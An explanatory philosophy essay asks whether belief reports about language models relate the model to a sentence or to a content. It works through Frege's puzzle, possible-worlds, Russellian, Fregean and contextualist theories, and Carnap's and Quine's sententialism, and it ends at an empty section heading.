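# What a belief report about a language model relates the model to: a sentence or a content

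## What is being asked when someone says that a language model believes something?

"The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is a belief report, a statement of the form "X believes that S". People make belief reports about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to explain an answer or predict the next one, and the models produce similar statements about themselves. Philosophers of language were arguing about what the words after "believes" contribute to these reports long before anyone made them about machines, and the question is hard even when the believer is a person.

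Those words, "that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", are the that-clause. It contains a complete English sentence, and a French sentence can mean the same thing. What the two sentences share is their content, which philosophers also call a proposition. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, follows the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in saying that sentences depend on a language and have contents, while propositions are contents and don't depend on any language.

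A belief report could relate the model to either a sentence or a content. On the propositional account, it relates the model to the content that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and the reporter uses the English words only to pick out that content. On the metalinguistic account, also called sententialism, it relates the model to the sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". A compromise, the interpreted logical form, pairs the words of the clause with the things they refer to. Felappi calls the propositional account the face-value theory but defends the metalinguistic account, so the wording of the report does not settle which account is right. Some related constructions suggest a relation to contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* lists "Jack believes what Jill said" among belief reports, and that report has no that-clause to contain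 a sentence.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes reusing the philosopher David Lewis's template for belief reports for AI systems. In the running example, the report would be roughly that the model believes, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that the sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" expresses in a given context. Philosophers call this degree a credence and give it as a probability. The sentence serves only to identify the proposition the model is said to believe, whereas a sententialist would take the report to relate the model to the sentence itself.

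### Three questions that run together

Arguments about whether models "really" believe things tend to mix up three questions: what a belief report means, what state of the model would make it true, and whether any model is ever in such a state. The subject here is the first question, which can be addressed without settling the other two. Even someone who thinks that no machine believes anything has to understand the claim that a model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* in order to deny it.

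Philosophers disagree about how much has to go on inside a believer for a belief report to be true. Curry defends interpretivism, the view that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, which makes no demands on inner mechanism. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world and dispositions to act on them, but they do not regard the evidence about action as decisive for language models. Another dispute is about method. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match circuits or internal features with beliefs are too fragile for researchers to rely on as heavily as they do, and that interpretation should start from behaviour.

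Most of the controversy has been over whether language models have beliefs at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs on every viable interpretationist theory of belief and every viable theory that ties belief to narrow dispositions. Some of these theories, however, may also imply that a thermometer has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to models gives some defeasible reason to think the ascriptions correct. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, investigated empirically whether a single degree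 of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, lets an observer predict its responses to new prompts. They found this description useful for highly capable models, but a sceptic can accept that finding and still deny that the models have beliefs.

David Chalmers coined the term *quasi-belief* for people who don't want to take sides on whether a system really believes something. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that p. Interpretivists define belief in the same words, but Chalmers only stipulates a meaning for his term and doesn't claim that quasi-belief is belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has some. Congdon thinks this standard is too low.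 He eventually wants to know whether a model has real beliefs, and he adds that an instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. That objection may prove less than he wants, because it shows that a report about a model should specify the conversation but doesn't show that there is nothing to report. Chalmers compares unstable verdicts with cases of "in-between" believing in people, who can also lack a definite belief while holding something like one in a particular context.

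The definition of quasi-belief does not settle whether a belief report relates a model to a sentence or a content, however, because the phrase "that p" occurs on both sides of the definition. Suppose a model answers yes when a user asks whether Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, but no when the user asks the same about Samuel Clemens, which was Twain's legal name. Whether the model quasi-believes that Samuel Clemens wrote the book depends on whether the "appropriate scheme" interprets the model by sentences or by contents, and the definition does not specify a scheme.

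### Frege's puzzle

The Twain and Clemens case is a version of a puzzle that Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. It is cleaner with a human believer. Ann owns a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* with Mark Twain's name on the cover. She also knows a man in her town as Samuel Clemens, and takes him for a retired river pilot who never published a line. The author and the pilot are the same man, and Ann has no idea of it. Consider two reports:

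- Ann believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.
- Ann believes that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

Most people will call the report with "Mark Twain" true and the report with "Samuel Clemens" false, though the two reports differ only in which name they use for the same man. Outside belief reports, swapping the names doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. If Mark Twain wrote the book, then so did Samuel Clemens. A name may contribute only its bearer to the meaning of such sentences, but after "believes", something more seems to matter.

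The verdicts about such reports also follow from principles that connect what people accept with what they believe, so they have support even if intuitions about the reports are unreliable. The best known of these principles is disquotation, named by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. The full version adds a context and a time, because someone who accepts "I am hungry" does not thereby believe that her neighbour is hungry, and because people change their minds. According to converse disquotation, anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently denies a sentence, or withholds acceptance from it, does not believe what it expresses.

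Ann accepts "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", so by disquotation alone she believes that Mark Twain wrote it. She also accepts "Samuel Clemens did not write *Huckleberry Finn*", so she believes that Samuel Clemens did not write it. If we can substitute "Samuel Clemens" for "Mark Twain" in the first report, Ann also believes that Samuel Clemens wrote the book. Her beliefs would then flatly contradict each other, which is a mark of irrationality. But Ann is not irrational, because she has reasoned correctly and just doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. So either the substitution is illegitimate or an earlier step is wrong.

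Converse disquotation makes the problem worse, because the contradiction is now in the reporter's claims rather than in Ann's beliefs. Ann denies "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", so she does not believe that Samuel Clemens wrote it. But replacing "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens" in the true report of her belief implies that she does. The reporter has then both affirmed and denied that Ann believes Samuel Clemens wrote the book, and no charitable interpretation of her state of mind can resolve that.

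Kripke (1979) resisted the natural conclusion that coreferring names are not interchangeable after "believes". He was sympathetic to John Stuart Mill's view that a name's only function is to refer to its bearer, and he argued that the fault may lie in the practice of reporting beliefs rather than in Mill's view. The puzzle at first favours the view that a belief report relates the believer to a sentence. Swapping the names produces a different sentence, so it is unsurprising if the report changes from true to false. A defender of contents must either find two contents where there is only one man and one book, or accept that the report about Samuel Clemens is true and explain why it sounds wrong.

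Web text links Twain's two names so often that a large model is unlikely to fail to connect them, though it could fail with less famous pairs. But to apply the puzzle to a model at all, we have to say what it would be for a model to accept a sentence, and that requires some facts about how models work.

### What a language model does with a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Its input, the prompt, includes the conversation so far when the model is used in a chat. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the prompt is "The author of *Huckleberry Finn* is" and the model gives "Mark" a probability of 0.8, "Samuel" 0.1, and the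 rest to tokens such as "the" and "an". Its answer will usually begin with "Mark" and occasionally with "Samuel", although the model itself has not changed between runs.

These probabilities belong to tokens, so the 0.8 is not the model's credence that Mark Twain wrote the book. Continuations that begin with "Samuel" or "the" may name the same man. To get a credence in a content, one has to add up the probabilities of the continuations that express it. That requires first deciding when two strings of words express the same content, which one cannot do from the probabilities alone.

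Training fixes a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are numbers that the network computes from the weights and the current text, so they differ with every prompt. Chalmers maps this onto the distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and this belief is dispositional. An active judgement that they make when the question comes up is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" can therefore be a claim about what the weights dispose the system to do or about what is happening in it during one answer.

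The believer may not even be the model. According to the Simons Foundation's announcement of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a "thread", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If he is right, two users can be talking to two believers that run on the same weights, and "the model" is an imprecise name for either of them.

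A model will output "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" if a user asks who wrote the book, and it will output the same tokens if a user asks it to repeat the sentence. Disquotation is meant to apply only when a speaker sincerely accepts a sentence, and the tokens do not show whether the model does. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models can recognise the difference in others. They used sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd as assertions but fine when the speaker is reading the first half off a worksheet. They asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when said by a character called Robin. When Robin was reading aloud, the share of yes answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the rises were 6 and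 15 points respectively.

So the models do distinguish asserting from reciting. But Zheng and colleagues also tested what each model would say in Robin's position, and found that its judgements as a listener did not follow from its own choices as a speaker. They conclude that the models have learned a fact about a famous kind of sentence rather than a requirement on speakers. Robin is also only a character in a prompt, so it is a separate question whether a model's own outputs are ever sincere assertions, or even have meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that they have meaning.

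Converse disquotation is even less reliable for models. Kripke exempted reticent speakers, since a person can keep quiet about something she believes. Developers train chat models to decline whole classes of questions, so when such a model does not assent to a sentence, a lack of belief is only one possible explanation.

### Self-reports and attributions from behaviour

Belief reports about models come from the models themselves or from observers. If a user asks a model whether it believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and it answers, "Yes, I believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*," the answer is a self-report, in which the model has supplied the verb "believe", the that-clause and the names in it. If it answers only "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", it has made a statement about a novel, and an observer who reports a belief is inferring it from that answer.

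A report that rests on such an inference is a behavioural attribution. The evidence need not be an answer to the question at issue. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered the middle layer of a language model that seemed to carry the location of the Eiffel Tower, so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. It is natural to say that the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, though the edit had only a limited effect. Given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The travel advice alone fits the report "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" no better than it fits a report that calls the tower by its French name or describes it as the tallest structure in Paris in 1900, so the observer has to choose the words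 for the that-clause.

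## What does it mean for a belief report to name a content?

On the propositional account, an observer can replace the that-clause in a belief report with any other clause that has the same content without changing whether the report is true. So to apply the account, we need to know when two sentences have the same content, and philosophers disagree about that.

Felappi, in *Propositional Attitude Predicates and 'That'-Clauses*, divides the account into three claims: "believes" stands for a relation, the that-clause is a singular term (it picks out one thing, as a name does), and that thing is a proposition. "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" would then have the same form as "Mary loves Bill", with a proposition, the content of the belief, in Bill's place.

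*Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes* (Buchanan and Grzankowski 2019) distinguishes the content of a belief from what the belief is about. The comparison with love can obscure this distinction. Mary's love is about Bill, but the model's belief is about a novelist and a novel, not about the proposition that is its content. Buchanan and Grzankowski also point out that many relations to a proposition have nothing to do with believing it. A woman standing two feet from a notebook that contains a French sentence meaning that pugs snore is related to that proposition, but she need not believe it. A hard drive that stores the text of the Twain sentence is likewise related to its content without believing it. To believe that snow is white, someone has to be in a state that represents snow and whiteness.

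Buchanan and Grzankowski think that we use propositions only to keep track of how states such as beliefs represent things, and that propositions could serve this purpose without representing anything themselves. If so, a belief report can name a content without explaining how a physical state, in a brain or a computer, comes to represent anything.

### Why think that reports name contents?

Suppose the model believes everything Ann said, and Ann said that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. It follows that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. The simplest explanation is that what Ann says and what the model believes can be the same thing. That thing is unlikely to be Ann's sentence. If she also said "I am hungry", a model that believes her believes that Ann is hungry, not that it is hungry itself. The inference shows only that saying and believing have some object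 in common, so a sententialist could look for a more suitable linguistic object, but a content is the obvious candidate.

People with no common language also seem to share beliefs. Ann and a reader in Lyon who knows no English can both believe that Mark Twain wrote the book, and both disagree with someone who credits Nathaniel Hawthorne. On the propositional account, they agree because they believe the same content.

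When a cat hears someone open a can and comes running, it is natural to say that the cat believes food is on its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against the view that belief is a relation to sentences, since the cat almost certainly accepts no sentences. *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* offers a way to reject that view without concluding that belief is always a relation to contents. It proposes that the most basic beliefs, which people share with animals, do not represent situations in a way that could be true or false, and that only attitudes mediated by language are propositional. On that view, the cat's belief has no content for a report to name. The cat is only indirect evidence about language models, which do everything through words. The case bears on them only if "believes" means the same in reports about cats and reports about models, though nothing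 in ordinary usage suggests that the word is ambiguous.

### Contents as sets of possible worlds

Take again the model that says yes about Mark Twain and no about Samuel Clemens, and grant for the sake of argument that its answers express beliefs. A theory of contents should tell us whether each of these clauses reports the same belief as "that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*":

- that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*
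- that *Huckleberry Finn* was written by Mark Twain
- that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and there is no largest prime number
- que Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*

The added clause about primes is a mathematical truth and could not have been false, so the longer sentence is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as the original. This makes the two sentences necessarily equivalent.

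Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys three theories of what contents are and asks whether any single notion of a proposition can fill all the roles philosophers have given it. The simplest theory, held by Jaakko Hintikka, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, identifies a content with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The content of our example is the set of all worlds in which Twain wrote the book, and to believe it is, roughly, to take the actual world to be one of them.

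Two sentences then have the same content exactly when they are true in the same worlds, and all four clauses are. This includes the Clemens clause, assuming that identity is necessary, because Twain and Clemens are one man and so there is no world in which only one of them wrote the book.

Sets of possible worlds are too coarse to serve as contents for many purposes. "2 + 2 = 4" and "arithmetic is incomplete" are both true in every world, so they have the same content. Yet most five-year-olds know that 2 + 2 = 4 and could not even consider whether arithmetic is incomplete. Arithmetic errors also share a single content, the empty set, because they are true in no world. If a model outputs "17 × 24 = 418" (the answer is 408), the content is the same as that of "2 + 2 = 5", but anyone testing the model's arithmetic needs to tell these errors apart.

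One response is to replace worlds with something finer, such as Jon Barwise and John Perry's situations, which are parts of worlds. But according to the encyclopedia article *Propositional Attitudes*, Scott Soames showed in 1987 that versions of the problem recur whichever circumstances one uses in place of worlds.

Stalnaker kept sets of worlds as contents but allowed for exceptional cases, in which a report relates the believer to a proposition other than the one its that-clause normally expresses. In mathematics, that other proposition is most naturally one about words. Someone who doubts that arithmetic is incomplete could be doubting whether the sentence "arithmetic is incomplete" expresses a truth, and in some worlds it doesn't, because the words mean something else there. This may well be the right account of mathematical doubt, but it makes the sentence part of what the person believes,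 so accepting it means accepting a good deal of the metalinguistic account.

### Contents made of objects and properties

Bertrand Russell thought that some propositions contain the very things they are about. On a Russellian theory, the content of our example consists of the relation of writing, the man and the book. Russell himself thought that very few things could be parts of propositions. A person can see the same apple twice without realising it, so he held that we think of apples only through descriptions, such as "the cause of this visual experience". His modern followers let ordinary people and objects be parts of contents.

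This structure solves the problem about primes, because the longer sentence has a content with extra parts. The French clause has the same content as the English one, because it concerns the same man, relation and book. The passive is less clear. It has a different content if the parts of a content follow the order of the words. But *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (Crimmins and Perry 1989) analyses a sentence about one knight smiting another by giving each knight a role, as smiter or smitten. If a content just gives Twain the role of writer and the book the role of thing written, in no particular order, the active and the passive have the same content.

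The Clemens clause has the same content, so the theory implies that our model, which denies that Samuel Clemens wrote the book, believes that he did. This is the main objection to the theory. Naive Russellians accept the result, for people as well as models. Most of them say that "Ann believes that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is true but misleading, like "John is sober today" said of a man who never drinks. The report wrongly suggests that Ann would accept the sentence about Clemens.

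Naive Russellians also have to weaken the principles behind Frege's puzzle. On their view, believing a content and its negation is irrational only if one believes both in the same way. Ann thinks of the author and the pilot in different ways. When she denies the sentence about Clemens, it follows only that there is a way of grasping its content under which she doesn't accept it. Concluding that she doesn't believe the content at all would, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison, be like concluding that Sally didn't walk to school because she didn't walk there naked.

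It is hard to explain how the misleading suggestion arises. In Paul Grice's theory, hearers can work out what a speaker implies from what the speaker says, so speakers must have some grasp of the difference between the two. But most people think the report about Clemens is false. David Braun, himself a naive Russellian, avoids this difficulty by tracing our intuitions to the simple sentences "Mark Twain wrote it" and "Samuel Clemens wrote it", which differ in what they suggest even outside belief reports.

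Stephen Schiffer's objection concerns the people who report Ann's beliefs. Most of us believe that Ann believes Twain wrote the book, and that she doesn't believe Clemens wrote it. For a naive Russellian, those two beliefs of ours contradict each other. Ann's own contradiction was excusable because she didn't know that Twain was Clemens. We do know, so we don't have that excuse, yet we don't seem irrational.

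Naive Russellianism also allows true belief reports that lead people to wrong predictions. Someone who hears that Ann believes Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* will expect her to ask the old pilot to sign her copy, and she won't. Someone who hears the same about our model will expect it to answer yes when asked whether Clemens wrote the book, but it answers no. A naive Russellian can say that the prediction needs further information about how Ann or the model believes the content. This reply is coherent, but it leaves the report itself much less useful than people take it to be.

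### Contents made of senses

Frege held that a name has a sense as well as a referent. The sense is a way of presenting the referent, so "Mark Twain" might present the man as the author on the cover, and "Samuel Clemens" might present him as the pilot. A Fregean content is a structure of senses, so Ann can believe the content expressed with one name and not the content expressed with the other. Frege explained belief reports by saying that words after "believes" refer to their usual senses instead of their usual referents. Substitution fails because the two names refer to different senses inside the report.

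The clause about primes has a different content on this theory too. Frege treated active and passive sentences as expressing the same thought, so the passive clause expresses the same belief. The French clause does too, if its words have the same senses as the English ones.

Donald Davidson objected that it is implausible for words to change their reference inside a belief report. Philosophers who agree with him defend *semantic innocence*, the principle that a sentence expresses the same proposition inside a belief report as on its own. In "Mark Twain was a river pilot, and Ann believes that he wrote *Huckleberry Finn*," the word "he" gets its reference from "Mark Twain", which is outside the report and refers to the man. So "he" seems to refer to the man too, though Frege's theory requires it to refer to a sense. The sentence also doesn't specify how Ann thinks of him.

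Fregeans have two good replies. David Kaplan showed how to analyse such sentences without giving up senses. On his analysis, some sense presents Twain, and Ann believes the proposition that combines this sense with having written the book. Alternatively, a Fregean can let names keep their usual reference and make the verb sensitive to sense. In Quine's example "Giorgione was so-called because of his size", "Giorgione" refers to the painter as usual. But replacing it with his other name, "Barbarelli", makes the sentence false, because "so-called" depends on which name comes before it. "Believes" could similarly depend on senses. Semantic innocence is therefore an objection to Frege's shift in reference, not to senses as such.

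Variation between speakers is a more serious problem for Fregean contents. "Many people believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is true even if one of them thinks of him as the man with the white moustache and another as the author of *Tom Sawyer*. Words like "I" make the problem worse. Twain could truly have said "Ann believes that I wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", though Ann does not think of him in the way that he thinks of himself. And when Ann says "I am hungry" and the model believes her, it should believe the very thing she said. If that thing includes her first-person way of thinking of herself, the model can't believe it. So the inference that supported contents in general counts against Fregean contents.

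The usual reply is that the believer's sense only has to be similar enough to the reporter's. But if sharing a referent is enough, "Clemens" can again replace "Twain", and if the senses must match exactly, the problem of variation returns. The senses of a reporter who once visited Twain's house and a model that learned his name from text may have little in common besides their referent, so it matters a great deal how much similarity a Fregean requires.

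### Adding how the believer thinks of the object

Contextualists try to keep Russellian contents without allowing "Clemens" to replace "Twain" in belief reports. Crimmins and Perry take their main example from Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*. Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward, who is dressed in rags, and doesn't bow. Hendon believes that Edward Tudor is of royal blood but does not believe that the boy in front of him is. Crimmins and Perry want to count both reports as true.

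In their theory, beliefs are particular structures in the head, and each contains "notions", which stand for individuals. Miles has two notions of Edward that he hasn't connected. A belief report tacitly refers to a notion, as "It's raining" tacitly refers to a place. Applied to our example, the report is true just in case the model has a belief *b* such that:

- the content of *b* is the Russellian proposition that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and
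- the notion that supplies the writer in *b* is the one that the report is tacitly about.

Changing the name in a belief report can change which notion the report is about, even though "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" contribute the same man to the content. Crimmins and Perry compare this to a phone call from Palo Alto to London. If the caller says "It's exactly 11 A.M.", she is talking about the time in Palo Alto, but if she says "It's exactly 8 P.M.", she is talking about the time in London. No word in either sentence stands for a time zone. Similarly, "Samuel Clemens" can direct attention to a notion that plays no part in the model's belief about the author, and then the report using that name is false.

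| Clause | Possible worlds | Russellian | Fregean | Contextualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens | same belief | same belief | different belief | same content, but the report can be false |
| Passive | same belief | same, if contents assign roles | same belief | same content, and normally the same notion |
| With primes added | same belief | different belief | different belief | different content |
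| French | same belief | same belief | same, if the senses match | same content, and normally the same notion |

The "normally" in the French row allows for cases like Kripke's puzzle about a Frenchman who doesn't realise that Londres is London.

Crimmins and Perry leave open what notions are. They could be words in a language of thought, something like file folders, or dispositions to produce a certain pattern of neural activation. A neural network might have dispositions of that kind. But the theory requires a model's different beliefs about Twain to share something. Crimmins and Perry consider a speaker who doesn't know that a man is blind and says, "He believes that that building is far away." The man has no visual notion of the building for the report to be about, so on their theory the report may fail to express any proposition, even though the natural reply is "He doesn't believe that."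 Reports about a model would face the same difficulty if the model had only a loose collection of responses to the name "Mark Twain" and no notion of Twain.

Many philosophers also object that nothing in the sentence stands for a notion. If what a sentence expresses can include parts that no word contributes, it is hard to see why "2 + 2 = 4" couldn't express that the speaker is going to the store. Mark Richard avoids this problem by treating "believes" itself as sensitive to context. In his theory, the conversation determines which of the reporter's words may represent which of the believer's thoughts.

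Richard's version has a problem when the reporter is confused about who the believer is. Suppose Ann uses one model under two product names and thinks it is two models. She might intend "Mark Twain" to represent one kind of thought when she talks about one product and another kind when she talks about the other. Since there is only one model, no way of matching words with thoughts satisfies both intentions, so Richard's version counts everything she says about its beliefs about Twain as false. Richard replied that such a report is true if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict, but his critics argue that this still counts some true reports as false.

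### When there is no single content to name

Some true reports don't seem to name any particular content. Crimmins and Perry mention "Barbara believes that the Twin Towers are over a foot tall." Similarly, we might report that a model believes *Huckleberry Finn* is more than ten pages long. The model may represent the book as a full-length novel, or as running to several hundred pages, and the report seems true either way. Crimmins and Perry also mention a boy, Timmy, who believes that the Tooth Fairy will make him rich. Because the Tooth Fairy doesn't exist, she can't be part of a Russellian content, so the words after "that" may express no proposition, yet the report can be true.

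Crimmins and Perry suggest that a report like the one about Barbara means only that she has some belief whose content falls within a range. On this view, not every that-clause names a content, but belief can still be a relation to contents. Timmy's case is easier for a Fregean, because a name can have a sense without a bearer.

Buchanan (2012), in *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?*, argues more radically that in some true belief reports, neither the that-clause nor the speaker can plausibly be taken to refer to a proposition. He thinks this puts pressure on the idea that belief is always an attitude to a proposition, and he would let some beliefs be relations to things of another kind. Barbara's case doesn't establish this, because a report can leave open which content she believes even if she believes a definite one. Buchanan's conclusion requires believers whose own states fit no single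 proposition. That is less far-fetched for a language model, whose answers may fit several nearby contents equally well. Some philosophers think that states that fit no single proposition have contents more like maps than like sentences.

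## Can a belief report name a sentence instead?

Sentences are easier to tell apart than contents. "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" are obviously different sentences, and so are "2 + 2 = 4" and "arithmetic is incomplete". The metalinguistic account uses this by treating "that" in a belief report like a pair of quotation marks. Some of its defenders also want to do without propositions. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, called propositions and similar entities "creatures of darkness", partly because it is so unclear when one is the same as another.

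The account fails if believing a sentence consists in saying it, being ready to say it, or understanding it. The reader in Lyon believes that Mark Twain wrote the book, but she has never come across the English sentence.

### Carnap's account

The logician Rudolf Carnap dealt with this difficulty in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Feldman (1975), in *Non-propositional analyses of belief*, sets out how Carnap's analysis works. In our example, it replaces the belief report with this claim:

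> The model is disposed to respond affirmatively to some sentence T of some language L, and T in L is synonymous with "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" in English.

The reader in Lyon passes this test because she assents to the French sentence. We use the English sentence only to classify her belief, just as a doctor in Boston can record her height in feet even though she has only measured it in centimetres.

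A great deal now depends on which sentences are synonymous. Carnap's answer was *intensional isomorphism*, which requires two sentences to have the same structure and equivalent parts. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, gives a simplified definition for a single formal language. Two expressions are L-equivalent if their equivalence is a logical truth of that language. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if we can turn one into the other using only these steps:

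- relabelling bound variables, such as the x in "there is an x such that ..."
- replacing a name with an L-equivalent name
- replacing a predicate with an L-equivalent predicate

If "wrote" and "authored" are L-equivalent, then "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Mark Twain authored *Huckleberry Finn*" are isomorphic, and believing one is believing the other. If mathematical truths count as logical ones, adding "and there is no largest prime number" produces a sentence that is L-equivalent to the original as a whole. But the longer sentence reports a different belief, because none of the permitted steps adds a clause. "Samuel Clemens" can replace "Mark Twain" only if the rules of the language guarantee that the names refer to the same man. If establishing that requires biographical evidence, the model can believe one sentence and not the other.

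Church showed that this criterion is still too loose. Let "P" be true of a positive whole number n just when n is less than 3, and "Q" just when there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Church had to assume Fermat's Last Theorem, which was not proved until the 1990s. If it holds, P and Q are true of exactly the same numbers, 1 and 2, and Carnap's rules let us replace "Q" with "P". But someone who doubts the theorem can believe that some number is Q and not P without believing that some number is P and not P. Church therefore required the exchanged parts to be synonymous, not just L-equivalent, and also let a single word replace a synonymous phrase. He called the result *synonymous isomorphism*.

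A metalinguistic account that uses a criterion like Church's gives much the same results as a Fregean account of contents. The two differ mainly in whether the that-clause names a sentence or a content.

Carnap's appeal to dispositions has a more serious problem. As Feldman points out, a chronic liar denies the sentences he believes, and someone with embarrassing opinions may assent to sentences she thinks are false. Asking how the person would respond if she were completely honest makes the analysis of belief circular, because being honest here means affirming what one believes. A model instructed to play a liar would also fail Carnap's test, whatever it believed.

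Carnap eventually dropped dispositions from his account and treated belief as a relation B between a believer, a sentence and a language. Behaviour can be evidence that B holds, but no description of behaviour entails it. The believer needn't know the language, and anyone who has B to a sentence also has it to every synonymous sentence of any language. This version is harder to refute, largely because Carnap says so little about B. Feldman points out that "believes the proposition expressed by this sentence in this language" also stands for a relation between a believer, a sentence and a language. If B is that relation, Carnap's account is correct but doesn't eliminate propositions.

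### Quine's account

Quine introduced the verb "believes-true" for the relation to a sentence. In our example, the model believes-true the English sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*." Quine said explicitly that the believer need not speak English, or any language. Even a mouse that is afraid of a cat can "fear true" an English sentence. Quine admitted that this way of talking is unnatural, but he compared it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise, which is accurate even though there were no clocks at the time.

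The cat that comes running when someone opens a can would count against the metalinguistic account only if believing a sentence required accepting it. Quine's notion of believing-true doesn't require acceptance, so the cat doesn't count against his account.

Quine had to mention the language because the same string of letters could mean different things in two languages. But naming the language is not enough when a sentence has two meanings in that language. If we report that the model believes the English sentence "Ann is at the bank", we still can't tell whether it thinks she is beside a river or talking to a cashier. Feldman considers ambiguity the most serious of his objections to Carnap's later account, and Quine's version seems to face the same objection.

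Quine disliked having to refer to languages, since it is unclear when we have one language and not two, but he didn't think propositions were any clearer. He pointed out that people who accept propositions can define "believes-true S in L" as "believes the proposition meant by S in L", so they can't call his verb obscure.

### Sentences in the report and sentences in the head

The sentence Carnap and Quine have in mind is the reporter's. Other philosophers, and some computer scientists, have looked for sentences inside the believer. In *Sentential Semantics for Propositional Attitudes* (1990), Haas wrote a grammar that translates English sentences about beliefs into logical formulas. He thought sentential theories naturally appealed to AI researchers because their programs often contained sentences of an artificial language. These sentences could be true or false, and the programs could make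 inferences from them, so researchers were tempted to call them the programs' beliefs.

In a slightly simplified notation, Haas's system allows two logical forms for our report:

- believe(model, –, "wrote(twain, huckfinn)")
- believe(model, twain, "wrote(x, huckfinn)")

When "twain" is inside the quotation marks, the report is true only if the model believes that exact formula. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. When "twain" is outside them, the report is true if the model believes the formula with x replaced by some unspecified term that represents Twain to the model. On this *de re* reading, we can replace "twain" with "clemens" without changing whether the report is true. Haas can therefore say that the report about Clemens is false *de dicto* and true *de re*.

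Haas also discusses a logical objection to sentential theories. If agents can know sentences, a sentence can be about whether an agent knows that very sentence. Let R be the sentence "The agent knows that R is false." If R is true, then the agent knows that R is false, and since only truths can be known, R is false. So R can't be true. But an agent who follows this reasoning seems to know that R is false, which would make R true. Many people took a related result by the logician Richard Montague to prove that sentential theories are inconsistent. Haas replies that other logicians have built consistent sentential theories without self-reference, and that rival theories can also become inconsistent if they allow self-reference. So the paradox gives us no reason to prefer contents to sentences.

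However, Haas's formulas belong to a language of thought in the believer's head, so his proposal differs from Carnap's and Quine's. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich explains that most defenders of sentences in the head are offering a hypothesis about what sort of thing a belief is, not an analysis of the ordinary concept. He imagines a tiny screen in his head that displays a sentence for each of his beliefs. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting his thought or behaviour, the sentences would be a mere by-product of his beliefs. To be what he believes, they would have to affect what he thinks or does. For example, "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" would have to be able to cause "Sven loves pasta" to appear.

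One can accept either view without the other. Someone could agree with Quine about the mouse but deny that it has sentences in its head. Someone else could think that a brain or a language model stores sentences, but that belief reports name the contents of those sentences. So finding something like sentences in a model's activations would show researchers how the model stores what it believes, but not whether "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" names an English sentence.

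### The translation argument

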